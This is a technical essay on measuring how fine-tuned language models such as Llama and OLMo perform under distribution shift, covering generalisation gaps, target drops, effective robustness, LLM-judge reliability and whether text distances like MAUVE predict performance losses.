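The Llama base model's gap of 29.01 can't be a result of fine-tuning. Training on Reddit posts raised Llama's news score by more than its Reddit score. Pretrained models often continue a text instead of summarising it, which may explain some of the base model's losses, though not why they were so much worse on news. OLMo's base model had a gap of only 2.64 on the same test sets, so a gap of 25 points would mean something quite different for the two models.

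A small gap can also mean that training did very little. One DPO version of OLMo scored 40.74 on Reddit and 41.70 on news, a gap of −0.96. The untuned model had already scored 41.78 on Reddit and 39.14 on news.

### Splitting the gap with a target-trained model

Some of the gap may exist because a high win rate is harder to get on news, even for a model trained on news. Some may be the cost of having trained on Reddit instead. A target-trained model separates the two. Llama with SFT on news scored 54.90 on news, so the gap for Llama with SFT on Reddit splits into:

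23.50 = (59.57 − 54.90) + (54.90 − 36.07) = 4.67 + 18.83

The first part, 4.67, is the difference between two models that were each tested on the kind of text they had trained on. It reflects how hard the texts are, how good the references are and how the judge treats them. Only the second part, 18.83, is the drop in score from training on the other domain.

The same calculation for OLMo gives 4.05 = 4.85 − 0.80. OLMo trained on Reddit did slightly better on news than OLMo trained on news, so none of its gap comes from a loss in transfer.

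Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, give these quantities names. The source drop is the generalisation gap. The target drop is the target-trained model's score minus the shifted model's score on the same test set, which is the loss that Wang and colleagues put in each cell of the MULTI-SUM matrix, with the sign reversed. The in-domain difference is what remains:

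source drop = target drop + in-domain difference

In their example, a model trained and tested on the same domain scores 90 on domain A, 80 on B and 70 on C.

| Trained on → tested on | Score | Source drop | Target drop | Their name for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | 75 | 15 | 5 | Classic |
| A → C | 75 | 15 | −5 | Observed |
| C → A | 85 | −15 | 5 | Unobserved |
| C → B | 85 | −15 | −5 | No challenge |

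The first two rows have the same source drop, but training on the target domain would have helped only in the first. In the third row, the model's score rises on the new domain, and a developer who looked only at the source drop would miss that the score could have risen further. Llama's move from Reddit to news is a "classic" shift and OLMo's is an "observed" one.

Calderon and colleagues measured the source drop and the target drop for 21 models on seven language tasks, across more than 14,000 shifts. For summarisation, they used Reddit posts on five subjects: drugs, fitness, politics, relationships and a video game. They scored each summary by how close its meaning was to the reference summary. T5-Large, an older model with 737 million parameters, averaged 62.40 on the subject it had trained on and 61.42 on the others. Its worst source drop was 4.62 and its worst target drop was 2.55.

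Across the fine-tuned summarisers, the score on a new subject had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the target-trained score and only 0.06 with the score on the original subject. A summariser's in-distribution score was therefore almost no help in predicting which new subjects it would do well on. The researchers also found that the in-domain difference explained 95% of the variation in the source drop. This is partly expected, because the source drop is the sum of the in-domain difference and the target drop, but it does show that the target drop varied little.

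They recommend reporting both drops, or the target drop if only one is possible. The target drop is harder to measure because it requires a second model trained on enough labelled data from the target domain, and this model should use the same method as the first. Karouzos and colleagues had no human preference labels for news, so they had no proper match for their Reddit-trained DPO model, which scored 58.09 on news. Its target drop is −3.19 compared with SFT on news, which scored 54.90, and 20.41 compared with DPO on the larger model's summaries, which scored 78.50. Neither figure isolates the effect of changing domain.

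A target-trained score isn't an upper limit either. Llama with SFT on both Reddit and news scored 57.31 on news, higher than with SFT on news alone. On Reddit posts, the news-trained version scored 66.20, beating the Reddit-trained one by more than 6 points. So the effect of transfer on the score depends on the direction, and this study has preference-tuning results for only one direction of each pair.

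### Effective robustness

Models that score higher on familiar data usually score higher on shifted data too. Someone comparing two training methods may therefore want to know whether a method helps on shifted data by more than its in-distribution score would predict. The extra amount is called effective robustness:

effective robustness = shifted score − β(in-distribution score)

Here β is a trend line fitted to many ordinary fine-tuned models. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) brought the method from computer vision to language models in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*. They tested over 350 models on SQuAD, the reading test most of them had been trained on, and on 15 other question-answering datasets. The trend was roughly straight after they converted each score x to its logit, ln(x ÷ (1 − x)).

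As an invented example, suppose that moving from Reddit to news lowers the logit of every ordinary summariser's win rate by 0.5. A model that wins 62% on Reddit should then win 49.7% on news, and one that wins 80% on Reddit should win 70.8%. Their gaps are 12.3 and 9.2 points, but both models have an effective robustness of zero because they are on the trend line. A third model that wins 62% on Reddit and 55% on news has an effective robustness of 5.3 points.

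Most of the models Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned, including those trained with methods designed to improve robustness, fell close to a single line relating SQuAD scores to scores on the other 15 datasets, whatever their architecture. Models that were prompted without any change to their weights were well above that line. The best fully fine-tuned model scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best model that learned from examples in its prompt, but did about as well on the other 15 datasets. These results come from old models and short factual answers, so win rates for summaries may not follow the same kind of line.

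Fitting a line takes far more models than most builders have. A simpler option is to compare two models with similar in-distribution scores. In the Llama results, GRPO was 3 points ahead of SFT on Reddit and almost 23 points ahead on news, which suggests that GRPO transfers better, if the judge scored the news summaries accurately.

Effective robustness is useful for studying training methods, but less useful for choosing a model to deploy. Like the gap, it penalises a high in-distribution score, so DPO would probably score below GRPO here, although the two are equally good on news and DPO is much better on Reddit.

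### Can the judge be trusted on the shifted set?

A judge can agree with people equally often on both test sets and still create a gap where none exists. Let w be the share of answers that people prefer to the reference. Let s be how often the judge also prefers the model's answer in those cases, and t how often it agrees when people prefer the reference. The judge's win rate is then:

m = w × s + (1 − w) × (1 − t)

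Suppose that people prefer the model's summary to the reference half the time on both Reddit and news. On Reddit, the judge agrees with them 75% of the time both when they prefer the model's summary (s) and when they prefer the reference (t), so it gives the model a win rate of 50%. On news, the judge leans towards the references, with s at 60% and t at 90%. It still agrees with people 75% of the time overall, but the model's win rate falls to 35%, so the model appears to do 15 points worse on news.

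A builder with enough human judgements from the shifted set can estimate s and t there and undo the error:

w = (m + t − 1) ÷ (s + t − 1) = (0.35 + 0.9 − 1) ÷ (0.6 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.5

Karouzos and colleagues checked their judge only on the engineering and cooking questions, using volunteers who needed no expertise. It agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other. That result is harder to interpret than it looks, because two raters who nearly always choose the same side will agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

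κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

One annotator agreed with the judge on 80% of the cooking answers, with a kappa of 0.30. Another agreed with it on 78% of the engineering answers, with a kappa of 0.55. Given these kappas, chance alone would have produced about 71% agreement on the cooking answers and 51% on the engineering answers, so the engineering result is better despite its lower raw agreement. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that raw agreement was 33 to 41 points higher than chance-corrected agreement for all 21 judges it tested. It also found that a judge's rank could change by as many as 14 places between benchmarks.

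Karouzos and colleagues did not compare GPT-5-nano's judgements with people's on the news summaries, where the largest gaps are. For summarisation, they cite earlier checks of GPT-4, which is a different judge. In Kirk and colleagues' small sample, GPT-4 gave the SFT model an 8% win rate on news, while people gave it 30%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges of harmful content can become less accurate when either the model being judged or the type of data changes.

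GPT-5-nano's judgements may also have been biased the other way. It chose the larger Llama model's summaries over the CNN/Daily Mail references in 96.5% of the pairs the team checked. The team took this as confirmation that those summaries were good enough to train on, and they may well be, since Stiennon and colleagues' labellers also had a low opinion of the references. But GPT-5-nano also scored the models trained to imitate those summaries, so the study's highest news win rates, around 83%, could partly measure how well a model copies a style that GPT-5-nano favours.

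Pseudo-labelling also made the summaries repetitive. The Llama model trained this way with DPO summarised articles about food trends, a Greek island and football using the same template, which opened with "The article discusses" and went on to what the author argues, describes or advises. Its win rate on news was still 78.5%. The judge could not detect the repetition because it was given one article at a time, and each summary was reasonable by itself. A builder can easily detect it by counting the most common opening phrases across the test set.

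The judge's instructions also affect the scores. When asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, a model trained on engineering questions answered that the vegetables soak up fat that would otherwise smoke and catch fire. The judge tended to accept answers like this under its ordinary prompt, so the team wrote a second prompt that asked for a professional culinary manner and no needless engineering jargon. Most models trained on engineering questions scored lower under the new prompt, but the SFT model trained on cooking questions also dropped by 3.49 points, so at least part of the decline came from a stricter standard. The new prompt also changes what counts as a good answer, and it isn't clear that people asking for cooking tips on Reddit want a professional manner.

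Judges seem to be least reliable on questions of this kind. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five model judges and three people rated the same answers to cultural questions. The correlation between judges and people was 88% as high as the correlation between people for answer quality, but only 58% and 66% as high for two more subjective criteria. The paper also warns that judges can agree with each other without agreeing with people, so a second model judge can't replace a human check. A second judge can still show whether a result depends on the choice of judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a judge repeated its earlier verdict 86% of the time, while different judges agreed only 76% of the time.

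### What to report

The minimum is a table with both scores for the fine-tuned model, its base model and a target-trained model. The table below is an example for Llama with SFT. Karouzos and colleagues give no intervals in their tables, so the 95% intervals here assume 500 texts in each test set.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 45.0 ± 4.4 | 16.0 ± 3.2 |
| SFT on Reddit | 59.6 ± 4.3 | 36.1 ± 4.2 |
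| SFT on news | 66.2 ± 4.1 | 54.9 ± 4.4 |

The builder should also calculate an interval for the gap. It is wider than the interval for either score because the gap is the difference between two uncertain scores from separate test sets. With 500 texts in each set, GRPO's gap would be 3.8 ± 6.1, which is compatible with no gap. The target drop compares two models on the same articles, so the builder should resample the articles and recalculate both win rates each time, which usually gives a narrower interval.

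None of these intervals accounts for variation between training runs. Llama scored 54.90 on news after SFT on news, but 35.22 after SFT on Reddit followed by SFT on news. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the late switch to news damaged skills the model had learned on Reddit. That doesn't explain why a model that never trained on Reddit did so much better on news. If each score comes from a single run, as seems likely, the difference might shrink or disappear with another random seed. Training the main models three times with different seeds would help show whether it does.

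Builders should also compare the models' answers with each other. The DPO and GRPO models both beat the news references about 58% of the time, but either could still write the better summary of most articles. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, prove that only a form of win rate accounts for both what people prefer and how common each case is, so a win rate holds only for the mix of texts in the test set. If the shifted set combines sports reports with court reports, each type needs its own score.

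*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) recommends recording whether the software could read each verdict and what it did when it couldn't. This matters because win rates usually leave out unreadable verdicts, which a judge may produce more often on long or unusual texts.

The human check should cover every model in the table, including the base and target-trained ones, and the builder should publish the human win rates next to the judge's. If the budget covers only one of the two test sets, the builder should check the shifted one, since earlier validation of the judge is less likely to apply there.

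## Whether a measured distance predicts how much worse a model does

Suppose a newspaper wants to use a summariser fine-tuned on Reddit posts. Before paying for reference summaries and judges, the developer wants to know how much worse the model will do on news. A measure of shift size would help if it predicted the model's scores on news. The developer can calculate MAUVE, the Δ-score and the other distances between texts without scoring the model, but few researchers have checked how well these distances predict scores, and the results conflict.

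### Calling a shift large because models do badly on it

Kirk and colleagues write in their abstract that RLHF generalises better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT), "particularly as the distribution shift between train and test becomes larger". Their evidence is that RLHF had a much smaller generalisation gap than SFT on Sequential Instructions but not on AlpacaEval. One chart places these test sets along an arrow labelled "More OOD", but neither the paper nor its appendices give a distance between any training set and test set. They call AlpacaEval the "easier" task and Sequential Instructions the "harder" one, so the order appears to come from how well the models did.

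If a larger shift just means one on which models do worse, it is circular to say that shift size predicts how much worse they do. The claim that RLHF's advantage over SFT grows with shift size is not quite true by definition, because it compares two methods, but SFT's own bad score helps to make Sequential Instructions the "larger" shift. Suppose SFT loses 10 points on test set A and 25 on test set B, while RLHF loses 10 on A and 5 on B. The average loss is 10 points on A and 15 on B, so B counts as the larger shift and RLHF's advantage seems to grow with shift size. If shift size were measured by RLHF's scores alone, A would be the larger shift.

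The same procedure produced Sequential Instructions and the training prompts, whereas AlpacaEval combines prompts from five sources, so a distance based on vocabulary or style could well reverse the order and put AlpacaEval further from the training data. This is a guess, but anyone could check it, because the Sequential Instructions prompts are public. The result would still be weak evidence about whether distance predicts performance, since a measure has a 50% chance of ordering two test sets correctly by luck.

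The three narrower splits of the Reddit data are a slightly better test. Each one separates the posts completely by length, sentiment or subreddit, so total variation on the chosen property is always 1, the maximum. Yet only the length split made the SFT models do much worse. Measuring how completely two sets differ in some property therefore does not show how much a summariser depends on that property.

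### Selecting test sets by distance and by difficulty

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) used both distance and difficulty to build BOSS, a benchmark of 20 datasets, in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*. BOSS covers five tasks with short or fixed answers, such as judging sentiment and finding names in a text. Each task has one training dataset and three shifted test sets.

They objected that earlier researchers had picked datasets by popularity, so some supposedly shifted test sets barely differed from the training data. For example, IMDb and SST, which are often paired for sentiment analysis, both consist of film reviews. To measure similarity, they converted every text into a vector with an embedding model called SimCSE, averaged the vectors in each dataset and took the cosine similarity of the averages. They discarded candidates that were too similar to the training data.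 They then fine-tuned T5-large on the training data and, within each type of source, favoured the dataset on which the model did worst.

Choosing hard datasets makes sense because if every model already does well on a benchmark, nobody can use it to find out whether a new training method helps. But it also means that the average drop on BOSS doesn't show how much performance a model will lose on a typical new source, and the selection favours datasets that happen to be hard for T5-large in particular. BOSS also can't be used to test whether distance predicts difficulty, because its builders looked for datasets that were both distant and difficult.

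Using the full list of candidates avoids this last problem. The table gives each sentiment dataset's similarity to the Amazon reviews used for training and the Amazon-trained model's accuracy on that dataset. Similarity is on a scale where identical averages score 100. The model's accuracy on Amazon reviews was 90.9%.

| Test set | Type of text | Similarity to Amazon | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
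| DSC | Product reviews, two classes | 86.0 | 95.6% |
| DynaSent | Sentences chosen or written to be hard for models | 57.3 | 47.4% |
| Yelp | Reviews of businesses | 49.2 | 89.3% |
| IMDb | Film reviews, two classes | 36.7 | 92.7% |
| SST | Sentences from film reviews | 33.7 | 75.2% |
| SemEval | Tweets | 24.7 | 49.9% |

The rank correlation between similarity and accuracy is 0.37, which could easily be a coincidence with only six datasets. DynaSent is the main exception. Without it the correlation is 0.90, but dropping a dataset because it doesn't fit is a bad way to test a measure. DynaSent and Yelp are the most similar pair in the study, at 89.0, yet the model's accuracy is 42 points lower on DynaSent. A plausible reason is that an average embedding reflects what the sentences are about, but not whether someone picked them to fool a model.

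Even the 0.90 overstates how well distance predicts performance, because DSC and IMDb have only positive and negative reviews, while the other datasets also have neutral ones, which makes them harder. Without those two, Yelp, SST and SemEval are in the expected order, but three datasets would be in that order by chance one time in six.

Yuan and colleagues also found that scores on shifted data can vary between models in a way that no distance between texts could predict. As models improved on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, their accuracy on a harder version called ANLI first fell and then rose, even though the distance between the two datasets stayed the same.

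### LENS: 192 shifts in real prompts

The largest test of whether distance predicts performance for instruction-following models is LENS, which Seegmiller and Preum published in April 2026. They started with WildChat, the collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and kept the first prompt and answer from 479,000 conversations classified as English. They then split these in three ways:

- By time, into 12 equal periods between April 2023 and May 2024, which they call months.
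- By user group, according to how early people started using the service and how many prompts they sent per day. They treated each internet address as one user. This gave eight groups with enough data.
- By place, using nine cities and regions, including California, Paris and Tokyo.

Seegmiller and Preum paired training data from one period, group or place with test prompts from another, creating 192 settings. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on each of 27 training sets, producing 81 models. Each model answered 100 prompts from each shifted test set it was paired with. A target-trained model, the same pretrained model fine-tuned on data that included the test set's own period, group or place, answered the same prompts. GPT-4o judged which answer was better or declared a tie.

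The table gives the averages. Lower values of MAUVE, the Δ-score and BLEU mean that the training and test prompts are further apart. The last column is for random samples of WildChat prompts.

| | Time | User group | Place | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAUVE | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| Δ-score | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| BLEU | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Lost to the target-trained model | 44.4% | 87.2% | 88.2% | – |
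| Won | 37.1% | 1.8% | 1.0% | – |
| Tied | 15.9% | 9.3% | 8.8% | – |

Within one kind of shift, models lose more comparisons as the measured distance grows. For shifts in time, a longer gap between the training data and the test month comes with a lower MAUVE score, which means greater distance, and a higher loss rate. For shifts in place, California and Tokyo are unusually close, with a MAUVE of 0.54, and the Tokyo-trained model loses 77% of comparisons on Californian prompts, against an average of 88%.

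Distance does not reliably predict the loss rate across different kinds of shift. By all three distances, user groups are closest to their training data, yet models lose almost as often on a new user group as on a new place. The move from Tokyo to California has the same MAUVE score as the average shift in time, but the loss rate is 77% for the move and 44% for the average shift in time.

The distances also change with the embedding model, even when the losses barely do. The Δ-score showed a shift over time with the larger Qwen model's embeddings but not with Llama's, although the two models' loss rates were similar (45.1% and 43.9%).

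### What a 73% loss rate means

Seegmiller and Preum report "large performance drops" in their abstract, with an average loss of 73%. The 73% is the share of comparisons that the shifted models lost, not a fall in answer quality. If a judge rated the shifted model's answers 7.9 out of 10 and the target-trained model's 8.0 on every prompt, the shifted model would lose every comparison, although its ratings would be only about 1% lower. The study gives no ratings that would show how much worse the answers were.

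A model also loses many comparisons against an equally good one. In the time comparisons, the shifted models lost 44.4% and won 37.1%, so evenly matched models with as many ties would each have lost about 41%. Out-of-date training data therefore raised the loss rate by less than 4 points on average. By contrast, models trained on data from another user group or place lost about 98% of the comparisons that were not ties.

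### Why don't user groups fit the pattern?

Seegmiller and Preum suggest that different groups use the model in systematically different ways, but this does not explain why the distances between the groups' prompts are so small. The explanations below are inferences from the study's design.

Much of the difference between 44% and 87% could come from how the training data of the compared models differs. In the time comparisons, the target-trained model's training set includes the other model's. In one example, one model is trained on months 0 to 2, the target-trained model is trained on months 0 to 5, and the test prompts come from month 5. Half of the target-trained model's data comes from months that the other model also trained on, and only about a sixth comes from the test month, so the two models should be similar. For user groups and places, all of the target-trained model's data comes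 from the same group or place as the test prompts, and none of the other model's does.

Because the two training sets are nested, they share fewer months as the gap between training and testing grows, so the models become less alike. Some of the rise in losses may come from this difference between the models rather than from the growing distance between the prompts.

But nesting can't explain why user groups and places have almost the same loss rate, since neither uses nested data. The rates may be similar because both are close to the maximum, with 9% of comparisons tied and 1% or 2% won. A shift to a new place could therefore do far more damage than a shift to a new user group without raising the loss rate much. Rating each answer would show whether it does.

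Repeated prompts are another possible cause. When Seegmiller and Preum read a sample of prompts, they found that heavy users of the service often reused a template. One common template asked for a very short reply to a message in a discussion. Because the researchers removed only exact duplicates, a target-trained model may have been trained on the same template with a different message filled in. It may also have been trained on other prompts by the people who wrote the test prompts. Ouyang and colleagues kept each OpenAI customer's prompts on one side of the split, but Seegmiller and Preum don't describe doing this with their users.

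Templates alone are unlikely to explain a loss rate of 87%, because people who used the service less wrote more varied prompts. We also don't know how common templates are, because the researchers read only 90 pairs of prompts, chosen to contrast the most typical training prompts with the least typical test prompts.

The study tests every pair of groups in both directions, and the model trained on the test group nearly always wins. Better training data in some groups therefore doesn't explain the result either. If one group's data produced a better model, that model would also win on the other group's prompts. Learning a group's preferred style of answer shouldn't help much, because GPT-4o was given only the prompt and the two answers, not a reference answer from that group.

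A result this lopsided needs a control that Seegmiller and Preum didn't run. They measured the distances between random samples, but they didn't fine-tune models on such samples and compare them. Those models should win about equally often, and if they didn't, something in the procedure would be at fault. A second check would be to remove every test prompt whose author or template appears in the target-trained model's data and recalculate the loss rate.

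### Other recent evidence

Work on pretraining supports the pattern over time. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compares models pretrained on text from different years. If L(s, t) is the error in predicting text from year t after training on year s, the excess error is:

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

This is a target drop, because it compares each model with one trained on the test year. Models did better on years close to their training year than on distant ones, and old models lost more on new text than new models did on old text. Total variation, JS divergence and MAUVE give the same value in both directions, so none of them could have predicted this asymmetry.

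Results from detectors of AI-written text are mixed. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) tested detectors trained on ChatGPT's output on text from other language models. On each of three embedding distances, the detectors' performance tended to fall less when a model's text was further from ChatGPT's. This may be because some of the more distant text was even less like human writing than ChatGPT's, which would make it easier to detect. A distance doesn't show whether text differs from ChatGPT's by being more or less like human writing.

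*A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026) found the expected relationship, with performance generally dropping more on more distant text. Four types of text were more distant from the others, mainly in simple features such as length, and three of the four had the largest drops. Detecting AI-written text is a very different task from summarising, so these results mostly show that the sign of the correlation can change between studies.

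### When the measured difference explains little of the drop

An older experiment on question answering shows that a measured difference may predict only a small part of a drop in performance. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) introduced new test sets for SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia. The passages came from Wikipedia, the New York Times, Reddit and Amazon reviews. Question writers received the same instructions and the passages were of matching length, so that little besides the source of the text would change.

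The researchers then tested over 100 models on the new questions. The average F1 score, which measures how many words a model's answer shares with a reference answer, fell by 3.8 points on the New York Times, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. The new questions were not much harder for people. When the researchers answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, their scores fell by 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points.

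Miller and colleagues sorted the questions into categories to find out whether a measurable difference could explain these drops. For example, a model that scores 100 on questions whose answers are noun phrases and 75 on questions about places would score 87.5 on a test with equal numbers of each. If a new test has 30% noun phrases and 70% places, the predicted score is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 75 = 82.5.

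The prediction assumes that the score within each category stays the same. If P(k) and Q(k) are the shares of category k in the old and new tests, and s(k) and s′(k) are the model's scores on it, the full drop is:

drop = Σ s(k) × (P(k) − Q(k)) + Σ Q(k) × (s(k) − s′(k))

The left-hand sum is the effect of the new mix of questions, which the researchers could predict from that mix and the model's old scores. The right-hand sum is the change in the model's performance within each category, and calculating it requires scores on the new test.

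The researchers sorted questions by syntactic divergence, which measures how differently the question and the sentence containing its answer are constructed. For Reddit, the change in the mix of categories predicted a drop of 1.9 points, so the other 12.1 of the 14.0 points came from lower scores within the categories. Sorting by answer type predicted a drop of 2 to 3 points. Sorting by the kind of reasoning required, which the researchers labelled by hand for 192 questions from each test, predicted almost none.

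The drop also varied a lot between models tested on the same texts. On Amazon reviews, XLNet, one of the strongest models at the time, lost 13.4 points, while an older model lost 21.0. The distance between Wikipedia and Amazon reviews is the same for every model, so at best it could predict the average drop. Miller and colleagues called for measures that could explain the differences they had found. These were 2020 models that gave short factual answers, but LENS suggests that the problem remains for models that write longer ones.

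### What the theory says

There is a well-known theoretical link between distance and error. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier that gives yes-or-no answers can do on new data. If h is the classifier, S the training distribution and T the new one, then:

error on T ≤ error on S + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here d(S, T) is a distance between the inputs of S and T. Two classifiers of the same type as h may disagree more often on one distribution than on the other, and d(S, T) is twice the largest such difference for any pair. Calculating it doesn't require correct answers, and researchers often use the proxy A-distance as a rough substitute. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of errors on S and T that any single classifier of that type can achieve. Estimating λ requires correct answers from the new distribution,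 and a developer who had those could score the model directly.

Without λ, the distance can be badly misleading. Suppose two offices receive the same mix of customer messages but disagree about whether a message is urgent 40% of the time. The inputs match, so d(S, T) is zero, and MAUVE or any other distance between the messages would also show no shift. But a classifier that perfectly matches one office's decisions is wrong 40% of the time at the other. No classifier can match both offices on the disputed messages, so λ is 0.4, and the bound correctly allows an error rate of 40%.

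Adding the office's name to each message would let one classifier satisfy both offices, so λ could fall to zero. But the inputs would then be easy to tell apart, so ½ d(S, T) could rise to 1 and the bound would allow any error rate. This is accurate, because a classifier that has never seen the second office's name might do anything when it appears.

The bound gives only the worst case, so it doesn't predict how much worse a model will do. In Arora and colleagues' 12 combinations of datasets, the training and test texts were so easy to tell apart that the bound would have ruled out almost nothing, yet accuracy rose in at least one combination. The theorem is also limited to classifiers with a single right answer for each input, so it doesn't cover win rates for summaries.

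### Four ways to state the size of a shift

Researchers could reasonably define shift size in four ways, and each has a different use.

A distance between texts is the only measure of shift that a developer can calculate without references, judges or scores, which makes it well suited to monitoring a service. If this month's prompts are much further from the fine-tuning data than last month's, someone should read a sample and test the model again, even if the distance can't predict how much worse the model will do. LENS suggests that distance may also predict drops in performance to some extent within one kind of shift. However, the distance depends on how the texts are represented, doesn't capture changes in the right answer, and can't be compared safely between kinds of shift.

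Defining shift size as the drop in performance avoids the need to predict that drop, which is what the model's users will notice. The target drop is the best version of this measure because it removes the effect of harder texts or better references. But the drop is different for every model, and finding it requires the testing that a measure of shift size was meant to make unnecessary. Using the drop to explain why a model did badly would also be circular.

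Benchmark builders who distrust all the measures can order the shifts by construction, for instance by testing on text from one, two and three years after the fine-tuning data. Anyone can verify this order, and it doesn't depend on an embedding model or on the models' scores. But it has no units, so it can't be used to tell whether three years is a larger shift than a move from Reddit to news. The order also may not match how much performance drops. DomainSum's levels of genre, style and topic predicted the order of BART's performance drops, but Llama's performance dropped by about the same amount at all three.

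The alternative to a single number is a profile that lists the differences in length, vocabulary, topic, answer format and source separately, along with one or two distances and their random baselines. A profile suits text best because two datasets can be close in one respect and far apart in another, but it can't rank test sets that differ in different ways. A long profile also makes it easy to look at the scores first and then pick whichever difference seems to explain them.

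For a published benchmark, a profile together with the target drop is the most defensible choice, as long as the builder doesn't present either as the size of the shift. Anyone who wants to use a distance to predict losses should first test it on several shifts of the same kind. This means measuring the distances and recording the predicted order of losses before scoring the models, and using the same kind of target-trained comparison model each time. A useless measure has a one in six chance of predicting the order correctly with three test sets, and a one in 120 chance with five.
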